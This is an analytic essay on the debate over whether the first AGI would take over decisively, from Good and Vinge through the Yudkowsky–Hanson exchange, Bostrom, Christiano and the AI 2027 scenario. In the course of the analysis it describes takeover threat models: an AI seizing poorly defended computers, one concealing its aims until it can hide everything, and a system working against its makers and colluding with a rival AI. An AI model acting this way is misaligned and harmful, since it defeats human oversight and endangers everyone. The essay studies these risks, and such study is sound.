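# Whether the first artificial general intelligence would settle the future: the debate over a single decisive takeoff

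## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. That work includes AI research, so an AGI could do the research needed to build a better successor, and the successor could do the same. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that it would run very fast, in an "intelligence explosion", and would end in superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

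In its strongest form, the claim is that the first AGI would pull so far ahead of every other system, company and government that its goals would decide the future, and nothing people had chosen would remain. Some writers agree that AI would advance rapidly but expect many systems to share in the advance. Others doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow.

### Four links in a chain

The bold claim joins four predictions:

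1. Self-improvement accelerates soon after AI reaches human level.
2. The first system to get there outruns all its rivals, and everyone who might defend against it.
3. Its aims are not aims that people would choose.
4. It fixes the outcome for good.

Remove any one of them and something still stands, though it is a different forecast each time.

Without the acceleration, AGI would be one very important invention among others, and a project six months ahead would stay roughly six months ahead. AI could still upend working life, and a system with bad aims could still do great harm, but being first would bring no special advantage. However, AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, points out that AI could reach superintelligence suddenly without recursive self-improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the bold claim, now thinks that ordinary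 improvement by human researchers may produce large enough leaps before recursive self-improvement begins.

If AI progress accelerates and rivals keep up with the leader, the world changes very fast and nobody controls it alone. What happens to people then depends on how the AI systems and their owners bargain, compete and fight.

If the first AGI wins outright but has aims that people would choose, it would still settle the future. The result would be a human-directed outcome, meaning a future shaped by what people chose or would endorse. It matters a great deal which people, because a system that faithfully obeys five executives has aims that somebody chose but that everyone else may hate. If every part of the claim holds except permanence, the result is a temporary takeover, which would be terrible but perhaps recoverable. Extinction is the exception, because a system that killed everyone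 and then broke down would have fixed the outcome for people without governing anything.

If each link has a probability of 0.8, a figure chosen for illustration, the whole chain has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41. A person who finds each step that likely should therefore find the conclusion slightly less likely than not. At 0.9 for each link, the result is 0.66, and at 0.5 it is 0.06, so two people can differ tenfold on the conclusion without disagreeing sharply about any single step.

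Each probability in the chain must be conditional on the links before it. The 0.8 for outrunning all rivals is the chance that the first system outruns them given that self-improvement has already accelerated. Without acceleration, the chance might be 0.1. The average over both cases is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66. Using that average in the chain counts the doubt about acceleration twice and gives 0.34 instead of the correct 0.41. The estimate for the system's aims must also assume acceleration, because developers with ten days to find and correct bad aims are in a much worse position than developers with ten years.

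The 0.41 figure covers only one route by which people could lose the future. If there is a one-in-four chance of the same outcome by another route in the remaining 0.59 of cases, the total probability rises to about 0.56. Such routes are easy to imagine. Many AI systems, none of them dominant, might gradually take over decisions from people, or a government might use obedient AI to make itself permanent. Hoffman's *Paths to singleton*, a framework for comparing takeoff arguments, adds that a world of several powerful agents may last, or may later give way to a single ruler. People could therefore still lose the future even if one link in the argument for a decisive takeoff fails.

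### Where the argument comes from

An early use of the word "singularity" appears in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how the ever faster progress of technology and changes in human life seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam's undated, one-sentence paraphrase is the only record of the conversation, and it does not mention machine intelligence. Alan Turing had come closer to the claim in 1951. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, quotes him as expecting thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control.

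The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could build successors superior to itself. He thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that people would soon be far less intelligent than their machines. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

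Good's definition sets the bar far above human level, so he also had to explain how a machine as clever as a person would lead to one much cleverer. He argued from cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would not be worth its price. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, though he gave no calculation. He also discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

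Good's argument covers the first link of the chain, but it doesn't establish how much better a machine's successor would be or how long the design would take. If each round brought half the gain of the round before, the gains would add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never passes 2. Good also didn't address rivals. A hundred ultraintelligent machines in a hundred countries would make human inventors just as unnecessary as one would. He left open what the machines' aims would be. His paper opens by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine, yet when he put its value at a "megakeynes" (a million times the worth to the world of the economist J. M. Keynes), he noted that it was uncertain whether the value was positive or negative, and that the human race might become redundant.

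Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the idea widely known. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, listed four ways to reach greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not ended as of 2026. He expected a runaway by comparison with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" trials in their heads thousands of times faster, and he argued that a mind that ran them faster still would open a similar gap. Vinge thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but passed over its most disturbing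 consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Yudkowsky took the idea from Vinge's fiction. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalls reading a sentence in *True Names* about a point where extrapolation breaks down, and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. In November 1996, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) announced an essay meant to drive home the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans. The essay's interim meaning of life was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies and resources this would require and proposed an institution for the purpose, and the Singularity Institute followed in July 2000. Yudkowsky had a very fast event in mind. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky,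 1999), he predicts a "madhouse" if it happens in public and "isn't over in milliseconds". He argued later, and separately, that one project would win.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

These authors were discussing different ideas, which Yudkowsky (2007) sorted into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The first meaning is the intelligence explosion, Good's idea that minds smarter than ours could make still smarter minds. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches superintelligence. The second meaning is a limit of prediction, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon and credits to Vinge. Its core claim is that a world with greater-than-human minds would be different in kind from ours. In the strong version, nobody can predict what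 such a mind would do without being at least as smart, so the future beyond that point is entirely unpredictable. The third meaning is steady acceleration, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that technological advances speed up further advances. In the strong version, progress follows curves so smooth that they can be used to predict the date AI will arrive.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, denies that this arrival limits prediction. They also deny the intelligence explosion, because faster minds would push progress above the trend. So evidence for smooth exponential progress in computing is not, on its own, evidence for an intelligence explosion, though writers often present it that way.

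In mathematical usage, "singularity" can also mean the time at which a modelled quantity goes to infinity. In a 2001 message, *Re: What is the singularity?*, Yudkowsky complained that people were confusing this meaning with Vinge's idea, and gave the example of a world-population curve that reaches infinity in 2029. The philosopher David Thorstad uses a similar example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), citing a 1960 model that predicted an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

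AISafety.info reports that people who work on AI alignment now seldom use the word "singularity". The term "intelligence explosion" has stayed in wider use, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three kinds. In a software explosion, better software alone is enough to drive rapid and accelerating progress. The second kind also needs AI to improve chip technology, and the third, a "full-stack" explosion, needs AI-driven gains in chip production as well.

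### How high, and how much control

Definitions of AGI vary, and the differences matter for forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review whose text was drafted by language models under the researchers' direction, defines AGI as the ability to perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. In a 2023 survey cited in the review, AI researchers gave dates for two stricter targets. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, when machines could take over every occupation. The 69-year gap comes from the question asked. Sarma and colleagues add that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very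 different conclusions.

The upper end of the scale is also poorly defined. The versions Thorstad collects range from a machine with 100 to 1,000 times the human level of general intelligence to one, described by the philosopher David Chalmers, that is as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Nobody has a unit for measuring either. A modest superintelligence might need only a few rounds of improvement, but a claim that machines will reach Chalmers's level needs much more support.

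A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world against all opposition, though the holder might decline to use it. A singleton, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a world government or a machine, and the singleton could come about by treaty, without any contest. Hoffman uses the word more narrowly, for a single superintelligent agent that controls everything, and considers such an agent stable almost by definition, since it would have both the motive and the means to suppress any challenger. In that usage, the fourth link follows almost automatically from the second. It does not in Bostrom's wider sense, because governments at the top of an order have often lost their place.

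### What "fast takeoff" runs together

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. When writers argue over whether it will be fast, they may mean any of four things.

The simplest measure of a takeoff is its duration. On Bostrom's scale, a fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which Bostrom would class as slow. Anyone who forecasts a fast takeoff must therefore expect doubling times that are very short or that keep shrinking.

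Progress is discontinuous when a new system lands well above the level that the earlier trend predicted. Continuity is independent of how long a takeoff lasts. A system whose ability doubled every week would improve a thousandfold in ten weeks without a jump, and a single jump worth ten years of progress could come during a century of otherwise slow progress. The term "slow takeoff" can be confusing, because the one that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicts is continuous but, as AISafety.info notes, ends in hyperbolic growth, with doubling times that shrink towards zero. Continuity mostly affects how much warning people get. Smooth progress gives them weaker versions of a dangerous system to study beforehand, though perhaps not for long.

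Takeoffs also differ in locality, meaning whether one project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world or many advance together. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, whose debate made this the central dispute, both expected very fast change eventually, but Yudkowsky expected it to happen suddenly and in one place, while Hanson expected it to be more gradual and spread out. Locality depends largely on what a leading project does with its discoveries. If it sells them, rents out its system or cannot stop leaks, rivals stay close, as Hoffman observes. If it keeps most of its progress in-house, it could at some point turn all its AI labour to self-improvement and leave them behind. Duration also matters, since a three-month lead is trivial in a thirty-year takeoff but may be decisive in a three-week one.

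The last question is how much the economy changes before superintelligence arrives. The doubling time of world output might shorten from decades to years and then to months, so that firms, armies and regulators already have powerful AI when superintelligence appears. Alternatively, the first superintelligence might appear in an economy much like that of the year before, where defenders have only ordinary tools. Forethought's distinctions help to separate these two scenarios. A software explosion could in principle happen inside a few data centres while the world outside barely changed, whereas a full-stack explosion requires building chip factories, which takes time and is visible to others.

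## The case that the first system decides everything

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued online for weeks about whether a single AI project could outpace the rest of the world. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is a nickname for an AI improving itself extremely fast. Yudkowsky's case depends on how much a mind gains by using its thinking to get better at thinking.

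### Returns on reinvested thinking

*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares an AI that rewrites its own software to an investor who uses the interest on bonds to buy more bonds, and so gets compound growth instead of the same sum every year. The AI's ability y grows in proportion to its current level, so dy/dt = my, and y grows as e^(mt). People also compound their knowledge, but *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) points out that they have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computing to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so Yudkowsky expects its growth curve to rise far more steeply than the human one.

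He sorts the possibilities by k, roughly the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k is below 1, self-improvement dies out. He imagines a world like this in which each gain in ability requires exponentially more computing, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only a little more than one. If k is slightly above 1, AIs gradually speed up the economy, an outcome he associates with Hanson. If k is far above 1 and the gains come quickly, the first AI to reach that state gets far ahead of everyone else.

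Quick returns matter as much as large ones. An investment that pays 0.1 per cent an hour, reinvested every hour, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that pays 100-fold at the end of the year. A self-improving AI would therefore start with its own code and with computers it could rent or steal, and leave chip factories for later.

Yudkowsky's "typical" intelligence explosion begins at a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government. The AI starts a series of self-improvements that doesn't level off, and after seconds, days, months or years (he is very unsure which) it can predict how proteins fold. It then orders custom proteins from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular machines. In 2020 an ordinary research team at DeepMind largely solved the prediction of protein structures with AlphaFold 2, a specialised program, and no takeoff followed. Designing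 molecular machines is harder, and Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might take some cleverer route, but he had placed protein folding late in the AI's self-improvement.

Yudkowsky also argues that an AI will either stall or race away, because a steady climb at a speed people can follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He compares this to flying through a keyhole. One reader objected under the post that the equation requires no such precision. With m fixed, growth is a smooth exponential for any value of m, and the mathematics is the same whether the doubling time is ten years or a day. Yudkowsky replied to another reader that human timescales fill only a small part of the range of possible speeds, so an AI is unlikely to land among them. That would be persuasive if the speed were picked at random, but people will do the early research and build the hardware, so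 the process starts at a human pace. Yudkowsky therefore has to show how soon it would exceed that pace.

### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky illustrates k with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a rackets court at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Each time the team drew the control rod out a little, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. When Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, the count instead doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later. With k at 1.0006, it had doubled fourteen times, growing about 16,000-fold. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he stresses how different the result would have been at 0.9994, which is only about a tenth of one per cent lower.

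The reaction in the pile grew slowly because it depended on delayed neutrons. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come from fission products that break down later, and without them k would have been only 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. In AI research, the delayed neutrons correspond to any step that takes months, such as building a chip factory. An explosion in Yudkowsky's sense requires the quick steps to sustain the growth on their own.

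The pile is good evidence that a small change in the cause of a feedback loop can completely change its behaviour. It isn't evidence that AI research is such a loop, and Yudkowsky writes that he intends no argument by analogy. Fermi understood uranium well enough to predict that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, but nobody can calculate k for AI research, and k may fall as researchers use up the easy ideas. A reader commenting on *Recursion, Magic*, another post from the 2008 debate, objected that an economy involves choices, unlike a chain reaction. A company may prefer to have its AI serve customers rather than design a successor. Yudkowsky thinks choice makes the danger worse, because an AI, unlike the pile, might undo the measures meant to control it.

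### Human and chimpanzee brains

Yudkowsky draws his evidence about minds from evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two species share most of their DNA, but only humans have been to the Moon. Natural selection produced this gap without foresight, by keeping whichever mutations worked. He also argues that there is no sign in the fossil record that each improvement took ten times as long as the one before. If a blind and steady process produced steady gains, a mind that applied its own growing intelligence to the same problem should produce accelerating ones.

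Yudkowsky's most careful version of the argument concerns energy. The brain uses roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with less. A species with little use for extra thinking would then evolve a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, such as in its immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew, so better mental "software" must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, and additional thinking must still have been worth the energy. This counts against any theory on which each step in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, at least up to the human level. It is much weaker evidence about what happens beyond that level. Yudkowsky notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, which suggests that the pressure for bigger brains had weakened.

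The Moon landing may also owe more to language than to brains. People outnumber chimpanzees, talk to each other and write things down, so knowledge builds up over centuries. If learning to accumulate knowledge was a threshold our species crossed once, no later mind can gain from crossing it again. Yudkowsky replies that people may be barely over it, because they have to teach skills slowly, while AIs could copy whole skills from one to another. But he leaves the question open, acknowledging that the first one per cent of the way may have been worth more than the other ninety-nine.

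Christiano explains the gap differently, arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness the way developers select AI systems. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who questions whether a large gain in intelligence has to bring an equally large gain in power. The comparison with chimpanzees still shows that a modest change in a brain's design can produce a vast range of new abilities. But the change took millions of years, and Yudkowsky himself said in 2008 that it only "lightly suggests" a similar threshold in AI.

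### Computing power waiting for software

If chips keep getting cheaper for decades before anyone works out the software for general intelligence, there will already be enough hardware to run enormous numbers of copies. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) calls this a "computing overhang" and describes how AIs could copy themselves across existing machines until they outnumbered people, perhaps thinking thousands or millions of times faster.

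Yudkowsky uses the idea to explain how an AI that has nearly stalled might suddenly take off. He imagines one running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned changes. It takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents a great many legally, and now has 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years shrink to five. Every later improvement to its code then applies to 10,000 times as much hardware, which may raise k above 1. Each chip may also have spare speed. Neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain's huge number of parallel connections mostly makes up for its slowness, but this was a guess, and one reader called it plainly false.

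In *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), her notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, the researcher Katja Grace asks why a project would have left computing power unused on the way to human-level AI if it is cheap and useful. She raises the same objection to the claim that a new AI could quickly learn everything on the internet, since an AI that could read at all would presumably have read most of it already.

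Later events support her objection. Companies now train language models on a large share of the public text on the internet, and they buy as many advanced chips as they can long before their systems reach human level. This uses up much of the overhang along the way. Some remains, because the computers that trained a system can afterwards run many copies of it, and a new method that made existing chips a hundred times more useful would immediately create a new overhang. But that method would then be the cause of the jump, so anyone who predicts the jump needs a reason to expect the method.

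### Why one project and not many

High returns don't by themselves produce a single winner. When Yudkowsky was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3, largely because China could cheaply import knowledge other countries already had. Human ancestors, by contrast, pulled steadily ahead of chimpanzees because their improved genes never spread to chimpanzees. Yudkowsky asks whether AI projects would be more like these countries or these species.

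Yudkowsky argues that a local takeoff is most likely when there are few leading projects, when they keep their research secret, and when their systems differ so much that an improvement to one is useless to another. The AI must also be able to expand onto far more hardware and still act as one agent. Under those conditions, he argues, a seven-day lead could grow into a large technological gap, because most of the gains come late and fast. Very high returns would make the other conditions unnecessary. If a simple trick gave its discoverer superintelligence within five seconds, a rival would be very unlikely to find it in that time. Yudkowsky does not find that extreme case plausible, but a milder version of it is the main reason for his confidence.

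He has also conceded to Hanson that chess programs improved faster once programmers published their code, which moved him "significantly" towards taking a shared takeoff seriously. Today's AI industry meets some of his conditions but not others. The leading companies keep many of their methods secret, but their language models share a basic design, so a good idea from one company can often work at another. A shared takeoff might not help people much, though, since better algorithms can spread from one AI to the next but can't easily pass into human brains.

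### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom gave the argument a more general form in *Superintelligence* (2014):

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

In this formula, a system's rate of improvement equals optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). Nobody can yet measure any of these quantities, so the formula can't be tested. It is useful mainly because it separates a prediction about effort from a prediction about difficulty, and a critic can challenge either one.

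Bostrom expects the effort that goes into improving the system to rise twice. First, a system near human level would attract money and researchers. Later, the system would reach what he calls the crossover, the point beyond which its own work drives most of its further improvement. Suppose that outside researchers supply 100 units of effort and the system supplies 1. If the system doubles its ability, the total rises from 101 to 102, which is barely noticeable. At the crossover the system also supplies 100 units, and the same doubling raises the total from 200 to 300. Two more doublings raise it to 500 and then 900. By then, the pace of improvement nearly doubles each time the system's ability does.

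Bostrom expects recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, to hold steady or even fall around human level, although research usually gets harder as people solve the easy problems. A design might lack only one insight and leap ahead when somebody found it. A project could also buy far more hardware, and its system could learn from existing books and articles. Observers might overestimate how hard the remaining steps are, because they see every system below human level as stupid and miss the progress among them. Bostrom concludes that the passage to superintelligence will probably take anywhere from minutes to years, though he doesn't rule out decades.

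Grace breaks this argument into ten steps and finds its account of the period before the crossover the least convincing. In her example, Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching. Google then saves 0.05 per cent of its time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast as it otherwise would have. Feedback this small takes a very long time to have much effect. Attracting more effort may not help much either. Grace found surprisingly little relationship between funding and technical progress in renewable energy, where public funding rose steeply around 1980, though she offers this as a single example.

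The Google case supports Grace less when the product is an AI researcher, because research makes up far more than 0.5 per cent of an AI company's work. Even so, if AI did half of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, the laboratory would only double its pace. For the large speed-ups Bostrom has in mind, AI would have to do nearly all of the work, including the slowest parts. Grace also argues that cheap hardware and unread books can each speed up progress only once, so a lasting explosion has to come from growing effort. This point is harder to answer, and Bostrom gives no estimate of how much effort one project would need to outweigh everyone else's.

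### Normal growth until a sudden end

By 2021 Yudkowsky acknowledged that AI based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had scaled up and become general much sooner than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. But he still expected a sudden end. In discussions with Christiano that year, he predicted that the world economy would keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until everyone died within seconds, whereas Christiano expects AI to make the economy grow very fast well before superintelligence arrives.

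Yudkowsky gives two main reasons for expecting so little warning. The first is that powerful AI would reach the economy slowly, because regulators and other institutions set the pace. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay comes afterwards, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. The second is that usefulness often depends on crossing a threshold. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first successful aeroplane weren't just aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. Similarly, an AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would have every reason to behave well until it could hide everything, at which point it might act. A small gain in skill could therefore completely change its conduct.

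The aeroplane supports only part of Yudkowsky's argument. The first flight was a threshold, but aircraft had little effect on the world economy until people had spent decades improving them. Yudkowsky's argument requires AI both to start working suddenly and to change the world suddenly. He thinks it will do both, because a sufficiently capable AI could bypass human institutions altogether and build its own tools.

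His forecast is also difficult to test. He expects ordinary economic growth right up to the end, and so would someone who thinks AI will never matter much, so we can't use ordinary growth to decide which of them is right. A few years of extraordinary growth without a catastrophe would count against both.

### One chance to get it right

Yudkowsky's best-known recent statement of the danger is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. Its makers would have to solve alignment, the problem of giving it the aims they want, before it became strong enough to take over, because after that it could stop them from correcting their mistakes. They would have only one chance, and Yudkowsky and Soares think they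 would almost certainly fail.

Some critics of the book believe that this argument still needs a sudden, local takeoff. They expect AI systems to gain power in successive waves, with no single release being decisive. Developers would find the faults in each wave and fix them in the next, as they did after Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved in public in 2023. One critic compares this to the genetic enhancement of people. Enhanced people might gradually take over the best jobs and most of the wealth, but there would be no day when someone created the first superhuman, who then seized the world.

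Defenders of the book reply that however slowly AI improves, there will be a first system that could take over if its aims were bad. Until then, developers will have experience only with systems too weak to succeed, though a failed takeover by one of those might teach them a great deal.

I think the defenders are right about the logic and the critics are right about what it leaves open.

The argument does not require an intelligence explosion, but it does require a threshold beyond which one system could defeat everyone else, including all the other AIs. In a gradual takeoff, those other AIs would be nearly as strong and might help people guard against the strongest. Slow progress would also let developers practice on systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous one, which is more useful than practicing on much weaker ones. But waves of AI systems could still gradually push people aside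 without any of them making a decisive move. The book's argument also does not depend on the first AGI in particular, because the system that crosses the threshold could be the tenth or the hundredth.

### A continuous takeoff with one or two winners

Progress could also be continuous and still leave the outcome to one or two systems. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes such a case month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of its AI to help build the next. In early 2026, its AI speeds up progress in algorithms to about one and a half times the pace without AI. By September 2027, a system called Agent-4 has raised that to about fifty times. A Chinese rival, which has stolen one of the earlier models, is roughly two months behind.

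At fifty times the normal pace, a two-month lead amounts to about eight years of ordinary research, and the seven-day lead in Yudkowsky's local takeoff amounts to almost one year. A small lead can thus become a large one without any sudden leap, since the difference between the two systems can keep growing even if the rival stays exactly two months behind. Whether the leader could use that difference to control the world is a separate question.

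The story splits into two endings after researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against its makers. A small committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, they do. Agent-4's successor eventually strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and builds a safer system, which leaves a handful of people in command of the world's most powerful AI. One or two systems dominate in both endings, but people decide which ending occurs, at a time when the leading AI is already far better than humans at research.

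A story this detailed is only one of many ways events could go. Its speed-ups are estimates, and its decisive months are still ahead as of October 2026. The most important estimate is that research goes from one and a half times its ordinary pace to fifty times in under two years. If slow experiments or a shortage of chips held the speed-up at three times, a two-month lead would be worth six months of ordinary research, and OpenBrain would face a strong competitor instead of the scenario's helpless one.

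## The case for a takeoff shared among many systems

AI could speed up its own development without leaving one project in charge. Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He pointed out that tools help improve other tools all the time, but the bursts of progress usually run out quickly. He counted at most three bursts in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

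### Thousands of small insights

Hanson's real-life example of an UberTool was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. His team invented the mouse, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, video conferencing and email. Engelbart understood the uses of the computer, the century's most powerful invention, long before most people did, and he led a skilled team for years. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

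In the posts that he and Yudkowsky collected, Hanson argues that most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He therefore doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. If intelligence also depends on many small insights, no project can find them all on its own, and a rival that lacks the latest one still has most of the others.

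Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He puts great weight on what he calls recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A better mouse made Engelbart's programmers a little quicker but left their brains as they were, whereas an AI that does research could produce a better researcher. This difference explains why an AI project might grow much faster than Engelbart's, but it doesn't show that the project could do without other people's discoveries.

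Hanson listed factors that decide how far a winner gets ahead, and Yudkowsky accepted all of them and added some of his own. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when each victory brings resources for the next. They shrink when information leaks, when competitors use the same standards and when firms buy from one another. When an AI company buys chips, for example, its supplier can use the money to build better chips for everyone. Hanson expected leaks and trade to outweigh crucial choices and compounding gains in AI, while Yudkowsky expected the opposite.

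### Hunting, farming and industry

Hanson's other argument comes from very long-run economic history. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* credits him as the first to study economic output, as well as population, over such a long period. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) modeled two million years of estimated world output as three periods of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and about a hundred times as fast as in the period before.

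He returned to the subject in 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he suggested that human-level machine intelligence could cause the next such change. Growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas, but speeds up as a larger economy lets people explore more ideas. According to figures from the article quoted by Econlib (2008), the past two transitions sped up growth by between 60 and 250 times, and the world economy now doubles in about fifteen years. These figures imply a doubling time of roughly 900 years for farming and 225,000 years for hunting.

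Hanson wrote that if the next transition is as large as those two, the economy would soon double every week to every month. His own inputs give a slower result, since fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks and divided by 60 is about three months. Even at three months per doubling, output would grow sixteenfold in a year. Hanson said that the data only "weakly" suggest a new mode, and two past transitions could hardly support a stronger claim.

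Hanson also expects AI to spread widely, as farming and industry did. The earliest great innovation produced a single winner, since our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth. But large parts of the world took up farming and industry and grew together. Hanson attributes this change mainly to information having become much easier to copy. A new way of growing grain can spread to the next valley, and a factory's methods can spread to a competitor.

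Hanson's history is less comforting for anyone who can't adopt the new method. He says that farmers displaced hunters and that industry displaced farmers. Many farming peoples shared in the gains of farming, but the hunters whose land they took did not. If AI systems are in the farmers' position, a takeoff shared among many of them could still leave people behind. The 2000 paper suggests that a transition might be gentler when the new method complements the old one. Farming replaced hunting, but factories still needed food and fibre from farms, which made the industrial revolution smoother. These two earlier transitions can't show whether AI will still need human work for long.

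Yudkowsky rejects Hanson's choice of comparisons. He thinks farming sets too low a standard for AI, which he would compare with the first animal brains and the first human brains. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to the method itself. Statistics about past projects help people plan new ones because people are known to underestimate how long projects take. The essay argues that no similar bias makes past economic eras useful for predicting what AI will do.

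According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thinks that human language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain. Evidence of important differences in design between human brains and those of other primates would move him towards Yudkowsky's view, as would other examples of one large innovation that greatly improved a whole system. In his more detailed forecasts, Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. His argument about leaks and trade doesn't depend on that forecast.

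### Almost as good, a little earlier

Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) relies on fewer assumptions about history. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the world.

He supports this with an economic argument. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could almost certainly have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it, and then collected six months of enormous profits. Investors would have strong reason to fund the earlier system. By the time the most powerful AI appeared, firms and armies would therefore already be using others nearly as strong.

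In their discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) also disagreed about what happens when AI begins to do AI research. Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers when it works about as fast as they do, and he guesses that AI systems would then take about a year to become twice as useful. He sees no reason for AI to lag behind people until it can double its abilities in ten seconds. If one system could go through an intelligence explosion in a day, he argues, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, so the explosion would have started then.

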